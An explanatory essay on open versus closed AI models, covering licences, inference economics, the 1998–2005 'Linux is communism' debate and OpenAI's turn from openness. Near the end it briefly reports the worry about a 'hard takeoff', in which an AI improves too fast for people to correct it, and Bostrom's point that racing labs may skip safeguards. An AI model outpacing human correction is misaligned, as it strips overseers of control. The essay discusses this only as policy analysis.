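# Open versus closed AI, and the charge of "AI communism"

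## What an open model is and who pays for it

The developer of an open AI model publishes it for anyone to download and run, while the developer of a closed model keeps it on private servers and lets people use it through an app or a paid connection. Companies, researchers and governments have disagreed for years about how the most capable models should reach the public. The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it would publish Kimi K3, a model close in ability to the best American ones. Dean W. Ball, head of strategic futures at the American developer OpenAI, responded that a world dominated by downloadable models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Critics once made the same charge against Linux, the free operating system.

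People who favour open models want to run AI on their own machines, to study it, and to avoid depending on a few companies that decide who gets access and at what price. Some large firms side with them for commercial reasons. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, joined Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies in an open letter warning the US government against "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. People who favour closed models want developers to be able to earn back what they spend on training, and to keep the power to refuse dangerous requests or withdraw a model. OpenAI and Google, among others, publish some models and keep their most capable ones for their own services.

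### Weights, training and inference

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer combines the weights with the user's text and calculates which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Running a trained model this way is called inference, and companies usually price it by the million tokens.

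Training sets a model's weights. A program feeds text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with more text. One example is Marin 535B, a model with 535 billion weights that the American non-profit Open Athena is building in public view. Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026) puts pretraining, the first and longest stage, at 18 trillion tokens, with 46.1 million tokens in each step, which means about 390,000 rounds of adjustment. In post-training, the next stage, developers use worked examples and rewards for correct answers to turn the text predictor into a model that follows instructions, writes code and uses tools.

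Many large models use a design called a mixture of experts, which activates only a fraction of their weights at a time. Moonshot's current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights and activates about 104 billion of them per inference, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Each token therefore takes under 4% of the arithmetic that using every weight would require. The design saves much less memory, because different tokens use different weights and all of them have to be readily available.

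### From closed models to open source

At the closed end of the range, the public can use a model only through its developer's products. When someone asks Claude Opus 5.5 a question in an app from Anthropic, the model's developer, they get an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

Outsiders can do more with paid access through an application programming interface, or API. Programmers connect their own software to the model, build products on it and pay for the tokens they use. In October 2026 OpenAI charged $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output for GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The model is still closed, because these customers cannot inspect the weights and lose access if OpenAI withdraws it.

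An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Moonshot AI began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. By 5 November they were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company that downloads them can alter the model for its own purposes and use it without sending Moonshot any data, and Moonshot cannot recall the copies.

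The weights do not show what text a model learned from or how its developer trained it. For example, a researcher who has only the weights can observe certain cultural assumptions in a model's output but cannot trace them to the training data. James Landay, a computer scientist who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the institute that downloadable weights alone are "open distribution" and do not make a model open.

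An open-source model comes with what others need to rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI that grants everyone four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. For a system to qualify, its developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may describe data they cannot share instead of releasing it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open-source OLMo models, gives a stricter definition in *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture at Harvard. He requires the training data itself, along with the weights and training code. He also describes openness as a spectrum, and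 places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway along it because Nvidia releases much but not all of their data.

Open Athena's Marin Snowball, from October 2026, is a current open-source model with 67 billion weights. Everything needed to reproduce it is public, according to Feuer's *Post-Training in the Open* (2026). Feuer estimates that it trails the best open-weight models of similar size by nine to fifteen months. This is partly because little high-quality data for the reinforcement learning stage of training is public. Feuer writes that other young laboratories buy this data from brokers under closed terms, which a project that publishes everything cannot do.

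The newest open-source models are smaller still. On 30 November 2026 the research institute Ai2 released five of them, along with their data, their code and 1,707 snapshots saved during training, so researchers can see when an ability appears. The largest has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*.

### What the licences allow

A developer who publishes weights attaches a licence that sets out what users may do with them. Permissive licences allow almost anything, including resale, as long as users keep the licence notice. The common ones are MIT and Apache 2.0, both inherited from ordinary software. Lambert lists the Chinese models DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 under MIT, and Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

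Revenue-limited licences give small users the same freedom but require large ones to negotiate. Moonshot moved towards this kind of licence in stages. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 copied the MIT wording, which lets anyone deal in the software "without restriction", but added that a company with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" in its product (ScanCode LicenseDB, *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*). Under the Kimi K3 licence, a business that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together have revenue of more than $20 million over twelve months, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The blog Interconnected called that threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The clause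 does not apply to a manufacturer of any size that runs K3 for its own staff.

Use-restricted licences forbid particular purposes. Meta attaches an acceptable-use policy to its Llama models. In its terms for the first three generations of Gemma, Google also reserved a right to restrict use remotely, which it gave up when it moved Gemma 4 to Apache 2.0. Some developers combine a use policy with a revenue threshold, as in the licence for MiniMax M3, another Chinese model.

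A model is open-source only if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking, so models released with revenue limits or use restrictions are open-weight instead. Moonshot itself describes K3 as "open weight". It is uncertain how well such terms would hold up because, as Lambert points out, much of this has yet to reach a court. Once other people have downloaded the weights, a developer has few ways to enforce the terms other than suing.

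### The cost of training and the cost of an answer

Training is a one-off expense that grows steeply with the size of the model. Ai2 needed about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia chips to pretrain the smallest of its five new models. The largest took about a week on sixteen such machines, or roughly 112 times as much computing. Much larger models need computing power beyond most universities and even most companies, as Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) observes. The final run is only part of the cost, because developers also have to pay for the versions they abandon. Marin's developers made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, and the one they released descends from a chain of 14.

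Inference costs money every time a model produces an answer. If training costs *F*, computing one answer costs *c*, and the model produces *n* answers over its life, the total cost is *F* + *cn* and the average cost per answer is *F*/*n* + *c*. A developer with many customers can spread *F* over many answers but still pays *c* for each one, although better chips and software reduce *c*.

A company that downloads the weights does not pay *F*, because the developer has already paid it, but it still pays *c* for each answer. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, an essay on the economics of Kimi K3, concludes that open weights are "not free to serve" and illustrates the difference between the two costs with round numbers. A firm that spends $1 million on research has spent that amount whether it sells $100,000 or $100 million worth of answers. If computing costs 50 cents for each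 dollar of sales, however, the computing bill is $50,000 in the first case and $50 million in the second.

An open model still costs money to run. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, some fifty to a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop, so a company that wants to run the model must buy or rent specialised machines. When Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, and most charged Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Releasing the weights had therefore not made K3 free to use, or even noticeably cheaper. Prices are an imperfect guide to the cost of running the model, though, since they include profit and perhaps a fee to Moonshot under the licence.

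A low price per token can also be misleading, because some models need more tokens than others for the same task. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million of output. A question of 10,000 tokens that each model answers in 2,000 costs 6 cents on Kimi K3 and 11 cents on Sol. If K3 needs about 5,300 tokens to answer and Sol still needs 2,000, both cost 11 cents. Stratechery cites reports that K3 uses significantly more tokens than Sol, enough to cancel its price advantage.

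### Weights as a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can easily prevent people from using it. Street lighting is an example. This definition is narrower than the everyday phrase, and it doesn't require that the thing do anyone much good or that a government supply it.

Weights are always non-rival, since a million people can copy the Kimi K3 files and the original still works as well as before. Whether they are also non-excludable depends on the developer. While the weights sit on a private server, the developer can shut out everyone who does not pay, and economists would class them as a club good, like a subscription television channel. Publishing them under a permissive licence gives up that control and brings them close to a pure public good. K3's licence falls in between, because Moonshot keeps a legal right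 to exclude large resellers that have not reached an agreement with it.

Computing power used to answer one customer is unavailable to the next, and the owner of the chips can turn anyone away. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its machines. Publishing the weights offered a way round the shortage, because other companies could then run the model in their own data centres. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that an open release can "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that others have invested in.

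The same release makes it harder to recover the cost of training. Suppose Moonshot charges *c* + *F*/*n* per answer, which covers computing and a share of the training cost. A rival with similar machines and a free copy of the weights has no training cost, so it can charge less than Moonshot and still profit at any price above *c*. Competition among hosts therefore pushes the price towards *c*, which covers none of *F*.

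The developer may still earn something. Stratechery describes a market with three suppliers of an identical product, each able to make ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Buyers want 25 units at a price of $20, so all three suppliers make sales at that price. The first earns $100 above its running costs and the second earns $50. The third earns nothing towards its fixed costs, such as research or debt, and eventually goes bankrupt. By the same logic, a developer that runs its own model more efficiently than other hosts can put the difference towards training. But the size of that surplus does not depend on what training cost, because buyers do not care what a supplier spent in the past.

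Developers who give weights away must therefore find money elsewhere or spend less, for instance through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access, and was the only provider of K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before the weights came out. K3's licence also lets Moonshot seek payment from large resellers. Other companies publish models because they sell a complement, a product that sells better when another becomes cheaper, as chips do when models are free. Open Athena relies on gifts. The family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, provided the computing power for Marin 535B.

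## 1998 to 2010: Linux is called communism

Linux is an operating system, the software that runs a computer's other programs, and anyone may copy, change and share it. Much of the software around its core comes from a project to write a free version of Unix, an operating system from AT&T's Bell Labs. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began the project in late 1983. He was partly reviving a practice from the first decades of digital computing, when buyers often did their own programming and manufacturers sent them source code, the human-readable text of a program, to help. Bell Labs had also licensed Unix to universities for as little as $150, according to *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026).

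Stallman wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL) for his software. It lets anyone sell, copy or alter a program, but whoever distributes an altered version must include the source code and grant the same freedoms. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, adopted the same licence. By 1998 a full Linux package contained about ten million lines of code, and Microsoft was studying it as a competitor to Windows.

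### What Microsoft's executives said

On 11 August 1998 Vinod Valloppillil, a Microsoft engineer, completed a confidential memo on open-source software. Eric Raymond, a programmer and writer, received a copy, added comments and published it over the Halloween weekend as *Halloween Document I* (1998). Salon (1998) reported on 4 November that Microsoft had confirmed the memo was authentic. Microsoft described it, however, as an engineering study that did not set policy. Raymond soon published a second leaked memo, which dealt more specifically with Linux.

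Valloppillil considered open source a serious commercial rival. It threatened Microsoft's revenue most directly in servers, the machines that run websites and company networks, and it was too credible for Microsoft to defeat by spreading doubts. Because many of its programmers were not working for money, Microsoft had to "target a process rather than a company". One tactic in the memo was to extend the common protocols that computers use to exchange data, which would make it harder for free programs to enter the market.

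Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, compared Linux to communism at a meeting for financial analysts on 27 July 2000 (Horwitz, 2000, *Steve Ballmer on Employee Turnover*). He was explaining that Linux was hard to compete with because it had no company behind it, cost nothing, and ran on the same hardware as Windows. He said it had "the characteristics of communism that people love so very, very much", and added, "That is, it's free." According to The Register's *MS' Ballmer: Linux is communism*, he also said he was not making fun of Linux, because the competition was real.

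In February 2001 Jim Allchin, Microsoft's head of Windows, called open source "an intellectual-property destroyer" and said the company had told American lawmakers of its concern, according to a CNET report that Webster (2001) reposted as *Microsoft Executive Says Linux Threatens Innovation*. "I'm an American, I believe in the American Way," he said in remarks quoted in The Register's *Open Source 'stifles' innovation*, and he worried that the government might encourage open source. Brian Behlendorf, founder of the software company CollabNet, responded that Microsoft was trying to paint the open-source community as "fascist".

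Ballmer's best-known remark came on 1 June 2001, when he called Linux "a cancer" in the Chicago Sun-Times. Box of Cables' *Stop quoting Steve Ballmer* complains that people almost always repeat it without its context. Cherry (2001), in *Linux Becoming Greater Threat to Microsoft*, observed that other Microsoft executives (Allchin, Bill Gates and Craig Mundie, a senior vice president) were attacking the GPL and the business model around it rather than Linux itself.

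Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman, brought up communism in a January 2005 interview with CNET, but he was not talking about Linux. Asked what was driving calls to reform patents and copyright (Ito, *Bill Gates calls free culture advocates communists*, 2005), he replied that support for intellectual property was growing. He then spoke of "new modern-day sort of communists" who wanted to remove the incentive for musicians, film-makers and software makers (The Register, *Gates holds forth on Red Menace of IP law reform*, 2005). He also conceded that the patent system could always be tuned (ADTmag, *Hoist the red flag comrades*, 2005).

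Within days, Gates denied that he had called those people communists. In *Gates Interview Part Four*, published on 13 January, he told Gizmodo that he had meant only the few who believe there should be no incentives for creative work. IPI, an American policy institute, praised the original remark on its blog and took it to include supporters of open-source software.

### The claim about incentives

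Communism ordinarily means common ownership of factories, land and other means of production, which communist governments in the twentieth century combined with state planning. Ballmer used the word to mean that Linux was free, and Gates told Gizmodo that he meant the belief that individuals should not get rich from what they do. Neither man was accusing Linux programmers of wanting that kind of ownership or planning. Both remarks rested on a claim that can be made without mentioning communism: if programs are free, nobody has a reason to pay for writing them.

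Mundie made this case most fully in a speech at New York University on 3 May 2001, which Microsoft published as *Prepared Text of Remarks by Craig Mundie, Microsoft Senior Vice President* (2001). In his account, successful software companies spent heavily on research, charged enough to make a profit, and put the profit into more research. Copyrights, patents and trade secrets gave investors a reason to expect their money back. He argued that the GPL broke this cycle because a company that distributed a product containing GPL code had to give away the whole product's source code, so customers would end up paying only for distribution. He called this the "viral aspect" of the licence. He compared open-source businesses to the internet companies that had just gone bankrupt after giving away their most valuable product in the hope of selling something else.

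The logic is the same as for AI models, and the pressure on prices is greater because copying a program costs almost nothing. If anyone may copy and resell the program, competition drives its price towards zero, and the original developer cannot recover the cost of writing it from sales.

This shows that selling copies will not pay for free software, but other sources of income still might. Mundie accepted that open source might work when supplied with hardware, as it had in the 1960s and 1970s, or for companies that sell services. He doubted whether such businesses could fund major investments or make easy-to-use software for ordinary consumers.

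Mundie also praised the tradition of publicly funded research, provided that companies could turn the results into their own products. He objected that the GPL prevented this. That objection does not apply to permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which let a company build a closed product on free code.

### Free software and open source

The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman led, answered Mundie the next day. In *The GNU General Public License Protects Software Freedoms* (2001), Stallman and Eben Moglen, the foundation's general counsel, argued that the licence existed to protect the freedom of users and programmers. Stallman sees free software as a matter of rights. He holds that users should be able to study, change and share a program, whether or not that is the most efficient way to produce software.

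In his reply to Gates, *Bill Gates and other communists* (2005), Stallman wrote that he was "not a communist" and accused Gates of lumping different laws together. He argued that copyright gave programmers little trouble, because people who write their own code own its copyright. Patents were dangerous because they cover ideas, and a large program combines thousands of ideas, so it might infringe hundreds of patents. Big companies could trade patent rights with one another, but small ones could not. Stallman quoted Gates's own warning to Microsoft staff in 1991 that the industry would be at "a complete standstill" if people had patented most of its ideas early on. Gates had defended intellectual property as an incentive, and Stallman replied that software patents protected large companies from new competitors.

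Stallman also addressed markets in the GNU Manifesto, his founding statement. Twelve of the 13 objections to free software that he answered there concerned markets and competition, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Long on Words, Short on Understanding*.

Raymond defended much of the same software for different reasons. From 1998, he and others promoted the name "open source" and emphasised that sharing code was a good way to build reliable programs. Raymond was furious when the writer Nikolai Bezroukov described his views as a form of "vulgar Marxist" thinking. In *A Response to Nikolai Bezroukov* (1999), he called himself a libertarian and "a friend of the free market", and pointed out that he had compared open-source development to a market in Adam Smith's sense. He considered open source and modern capitalism natural allies.

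In an April 2001 letter (LWN, 2001), Stallman wrote that his views and Raymond's were too far apart to count as one movement. Coleman (2006), summarising a study of each side's language, noted that free software advocates spoke of freedom, rights and community, while open-source advocates spoke of choice, markets and efficiency. Open source won over far more companies. Kelkar argues that its success gave developers freedom but did not achieve the original aim of freedom for ordinary computer users.

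Moglen, who was also a law professor at Columbia University, embraced the comparison that the other two rejected. His *dotCommunist Manifesto* (2003) rewrites Marx and Engels's *Communist Manifesto* for the digital age, in places almost line by line. Its central argument is that once giving everyone a copy of a work of knowledge or culture costs no more than giving it to one person, "it is no longer moral to exclude" anyone from it. By analogy, Moglen argued that if ancient Rome could have fed all its people for the cost of supplying Caesar's own table, they would have overthrown Caesar if anyone had been left to starve.

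Moglen also answered the objection that people need ownership as an incentive to create. He wrote that people had made music, art and technology long before anyone could own ideas, and that the free software movement had already produced an operating system that competed with Microsoft's. His seven demands included abolishing private property in ideas and developing software as a public good, work he expected voluntary associations of creators to do. The demands did not include having a government take over factories or plan production.

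Moglen's examples refute the strong claim that nobody creates without exclusive rights. They are weaker evidence about expensive work, because a programmer with a spare evening can write useful code but cannot build a chip factory. The moral argument depends on copies costing nothing, so it applies to an AI model's weights but not to its answers, which cost money to generate.

### Who paid for Linux

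In the 1998 memo, Valloppillil compared open-source programmers to hobbyists with full-time jobs elsewhere, though this was starting to change. A decade later, companies were paying for most of the work on the kernel, the core of Linux. Jonathan Corbet, editor of the Linux news site LWN, analysed the 2.8 million lines of code contributed between 24 December 2008 and 10 January 2010. He found that 75% came from people paid to write them, according to DBTA's *Majority of Linux Code Written by Paid Developers*. Another 18% came from people with no company affiliation, and he could not classify the remaining 7%. Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, contributed the most at 12%, followed by Intel at 8% and IBM and Novell at 6% each, as De Maesschalck (2010) reported in *75 percent of Linux code now written by paid developers*.

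The programmer Joel Spolsky had explained why companies would do this in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), on his blog Joel on Software. Complements are products used together, such as cars and petrol. A company gains if the complements of its own product become commodities, which many suppliers sell in identical form at the lowest sustainable price. Microsoft had made computers a commodity by licensing its operating system to IBM without exclusivity, then selling it to IBM's imitators. Competition made the machines cheap, more people bought them, and each machine needed an operating system.

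Linux let hardware companies use the same strategy against Microsoft. Suppose a customer will pay at most $10,000 for a server, including its operating system. If the operating system costs $2,000, the hardware maker can charge no more than $8,000. If the operating system is free, the maker can charge up to $10,000, and a company that sells 100,000 servers could earn up to $200 million more. That would pay for many programmers, even though they give their work away. Rivals can use the free code too, so competition would pass some of the gain on to customers.

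IBM made the largest public commitment to Linux. In December 2000 its chairman, Louis Gerstner, announced that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. He said Linux was growing twice as fast as Windows NT, Microsoft's system for servers, and might overtake it by 2004, according to Linux Today's *Gerstner: IBM To Place Billion-Dollar Bet*. Spolsky thought IBM also backed Linux because it was moving into consulting, and a client who spends less on software has more left to pay consultants to install and adapt it.

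The bet seems to have paid off quickly. Bill Zeitler, head of IBM's server business, said in January 2002 that the company had recouped most of the money in a year through sales of software and systems (Shankland, 2002, *IBM: Linux investment nearly recouped*), though this was IBM's own account. Much of the billion went on making IBM's products work with Linux, training its consultants and advertising. A ZDNet article that Webster (2005) reposted as *Ok, Who Got the Billion Dollars?* complained that little of it had reached projects IBM relied on, such as the web server Apache. Companies that fund a complement pay for the parts that help them sell something, so other parts of a free system can be underfunded.

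Spolsky also gave examples where the theory fits less well. Sun Microsystems supported free software to sell more of its computers, but it also promoted Java, a programming system whose programs run on any make of computer. This made Sun's own machines easier to replace. Commercial reasons for a free release are also easy to find after the event. Netscape's decision to publish its browser's code looked like a strategy for selling servers, but Spolsky thought it more likely that the managers had gone along with their programmers.

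### What the code is worth

Free programs have no price, so national statistics largely miss their value. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou tried to estimate it in a January 2024 working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*. They combined records of the open-source components inside companies' products with a scan of nearly nine million websites (Wladawsky-Berger, 2024, *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*). For each widely used package, they counted the lines of code, estimated how many hours a programmer would need to write them, and multiplied the hours by wages.

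The supply-side value, which is the cost of writing all of this software once, is estimated at $4.15 billion (range: $1.2 billion to $6.2 billion). The demand-side value, which is the cost if every company had to write its own copy of everything it uses, is estimated at $8.8 trillion (range: $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion). A package that costs $1 million to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $1 million to the supply-side total and $2 billion to the demand-side total.

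Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects to the larger figure. If free software vanished, someone would write a replacement and sell it to all the companies that need it, so they would not each rewrite it. The working paper's appendix considers that case and puts the value at $177 million, about 50,000 times less than $8.8 trillion. The objection is strong because the $8.8 trillion measures how much duplicated work sharing avoids, and most of that duplication would never happen.

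The supply-side figure bears more directly on Mundie's argument, because programmers wrote this code without selling copies of it. The figure is probably too low, because, as *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) points out, counting lines leaves out maintenance and non-technical work. But even several times $4.15 billion would be a modest sum for a worldwide industry, especially when hundreds of companies share the cost over many years.

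### How far the comparison with AI goes

Both sides of the AI dispute now use this history. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, defends open models by pointing out that Linux now runs every major cloud service, including most of Microsoft's own. He also says that Gates called Linux communism, but Gates did not do so in the 2005 interview. Huntley, in *AI as economic warfare*, supports open models but calls open source "a financial weapon", designed to stop others from making money, and wonders whether China is using it against the United States. IBM did hope that Linux would overtake a Microsoft product, but it backed Linux to increase its own sales, and Microsoft later built a large business on Linux too.

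The comparison holds well for companies' motives. A chip maker that supports free models is in much the same position as IBM was in 2001, since customers who pay less for the model can spend more on the hardware. This capitalist motive explains open models at least as well as the "AI communism" that an OpenAI strategist warned of in 2026.

It is much weaker on the cost of production. Programmers can write an operating system in pieces. Nearly 1,000 developers from more than 200 companies worked on each release of the kernel in the late 2000s, according to the Linux Foundation. An engineer could write the code for a single device, test it on an office computer and submit it, and the code would be useful as soon as others accepted it. No company needed to fund the whole project, and even Red Hat wrote only an eighth of the new code.

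A frontier training run is hard to divide up in this way. Each step adjusts the weights produced by the previous step, so thousands of chips have to work closely together for weeks or months. Someone must commit the money for those chips and their electricity before knowing how good the model will be. Volunteers can still prepare data, improve the training code and test the results, but they cannot each write a few of the weights. Ben Recht, a researcher whom Kelkar quotes, says an open alternative to the big AI companies needs "people, data, and compute". Linux mainly needed people, and the internet brought them together cheaply. Even Open Athena, whose developers work in public much as Linux programmers do, depends on donated computing power.

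Linux and open models also differ in what happens when a sponsor leaves. If IBM had lost interest in Linux, other companies could have carried on from the same code, and the next version would have kept nearly all the work in the last one. When a company stops publishing its models, users can still adapt the old weights, but someone has to raise the money again to train a stronger model from scratch.

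## 2015 to 2024: AI labs close their models and Llama reopens the question

### OpenAI's promise and its founders' doubts

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to publish everything. In the version on OpenAI's site in 2026, the company wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that sentence from the site at the time as ending "as is possible safely".

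OpenAI's founders had discussed limits on openness before they announced the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a June 2015 message in which Altman expected to keep discussing which work to open-source and which to hold back. That November, he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email congratulating him on a rocket landing and warning that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might be very dangerous. Internal Tech Emails (2026) identifies the sender as Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Hassabis pointed Musk to the blog post "Should AI Be Open?", and Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues.

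Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied the same morning. The blog post concerned a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves so fast that people have no time to correct it. Sutskever wrote that if a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was still right for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024).

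The cost of computing also pushed OpenAI to become more closed. In early 2017 the founders worked out that they would need billions of dollars a year, while the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors. They agreed to create a for-profit company but fell out over who would control it, and Musk left in February 2018. In 2024 he sued, complaining that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The case went before a jury in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

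The emails are awkward for both sides. Musk had agreed in private that OpenAI would share less over time. But Hassabis sent his email because Musk, Altman and others were praising open-source AI in interviews, which gave the public reason to expect more openness than the founders planned.

### GPT-2: what OpenAI feared and what it saw

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that it would publish less because of safety and security concerns. It first published less for these reasons in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on a familiar subject, but OpenAI needed a few tries to get a good sample, and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

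OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data, and published only a version about a twelfth of the size. It knew that other groups could build an equivalent, but intended the delay to keep their number small at first and to give researchers time to agree on rules for publication.

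Some researchers welcomed the experiment, but others were annoyed. In a post collected by Packt Hub, the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar told OpenAI that it was spreading fear and obstructing science, and that this was the "opposite of open".

From May, OpenAI released larger versions in stages and gave selected partners the biggest ones to study. It published the second-smallest, with about 350 million weights, reasoning that many groups could already train something similar. Much of the later policy debate depended on the same comparison between a new model and what was already available.

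OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, reporting that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or actual cases. In a Cornell University survey, respondents rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist propaganda.

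OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector also misclassified 5% of human writing, it would catch 95 of the machine-written articles but wrongly flag 495 human-written ones.

Nine months without visible harm is fairly good evidence of GPT-2's safety but weaker evidence about stronger models, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. GPT-2 is now mainly of historical interest, and the largest of the five small models that Ai2 gave away in November 2026 has almost twice as many weights.

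### GPT-3 and the paid interface

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API instead of repeating the experiment. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: the revenue would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such large models, and the company could cut off customers who misused the API but could not withdraw a published model. Customers had to pass a review before they launched a product.

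The API also let OpenAI see what people did with the model. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a trial then showed that the limit had little effect on violations. The company stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model, and it found some kinds of misuse it had hardly planned for, such as advertisements for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

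This is a strong argument for closed models, since the developer of a downloadable model would probably have learned much less. It is weaker as evidence that keeping models closed prevented harm, because nobody outside OpenAI could check the cases and a banned spammer could try another model once one was available.

By February 2023 OpenAI was saying "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness". The British policy institute Chatham House quoted the line in a 2024 essay. The essay complained that OpenAI no longer provided even basic documentation of its models and that Google had also stopped sharing its advances. It warned that a few companies could end up controlling the technology and keeping most of its benefits. As an alternative, it pointed to BLOOM, an open-source model from 2022 that more than 1,000 researchers built together and that worked in 46 languages. Even so, BLOOM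 needed a single large computer, which the French state provided.

OpenAI has since partly returned to open releases. In January 2025 Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, though its strongest models remain closed.

### Bostrom on openness and the race

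The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined Sutskever's worry at length in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He defined openness mainly as promptly publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and asked how it would affect the arrival of AI more capable than people.

The argument starts with the claim that openness spreads existing technology faster in the short run. Over a longer period it may also weaken the incentive to invest, as Craig Mundie of Microsoft had argued about the GPL. Companies still have some incentives to invest, though. Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start, and a mining company that invents a better technique profits from its own ore even if rivals copy it. Good researchers also like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that allows it can hire better people.

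Bostrom concluded that the effect of openness on progress depends on who chooses it. If one laboratory publishes more than it has to, progress probably speeds up a little. If a law or social norm forces every laboratory to publish, Bostrom could not say whether the lost incentives would outweigh the gains. In some economic models, even sharing research voluntarily can reduce the total amount of research, because it drives out more private research than it replaces.

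Bostrom considered the effect on the leader's advantage more important. If everyone has the same algorithms, laboratories differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader. Openness also reduces the advantage of being large, which Bostrom illustrated with a simple model. Suppose an AI system requires *k* new ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. In *y* years, a researcher working alone finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* researchers who share their results finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to find all *k*.

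With *ry* = 0.1 and a team of ten, *q*/*p* is about 6.6. If three ideas are missing, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If others have already published two of the three, the team is only about 6.6 times as likely. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows how publication helps small groups catch up.

A smaller lead makes it harder to pause for safety. Bostrom imagined a system that works but needs six more months before its developers can be sure of controlling it. A laboratory nine months ahead can do that work and still finish first, but one only two months ahead would have to let a rival overtake it, and that rival might be less careful. Similarly, if safety measures make a system slower, only a developer with a comfortable lead can adopt them and stay ahead. More rivals also make it more likely that at least one will skip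 safeguards. If each has a one in ten chance of doing so, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten.

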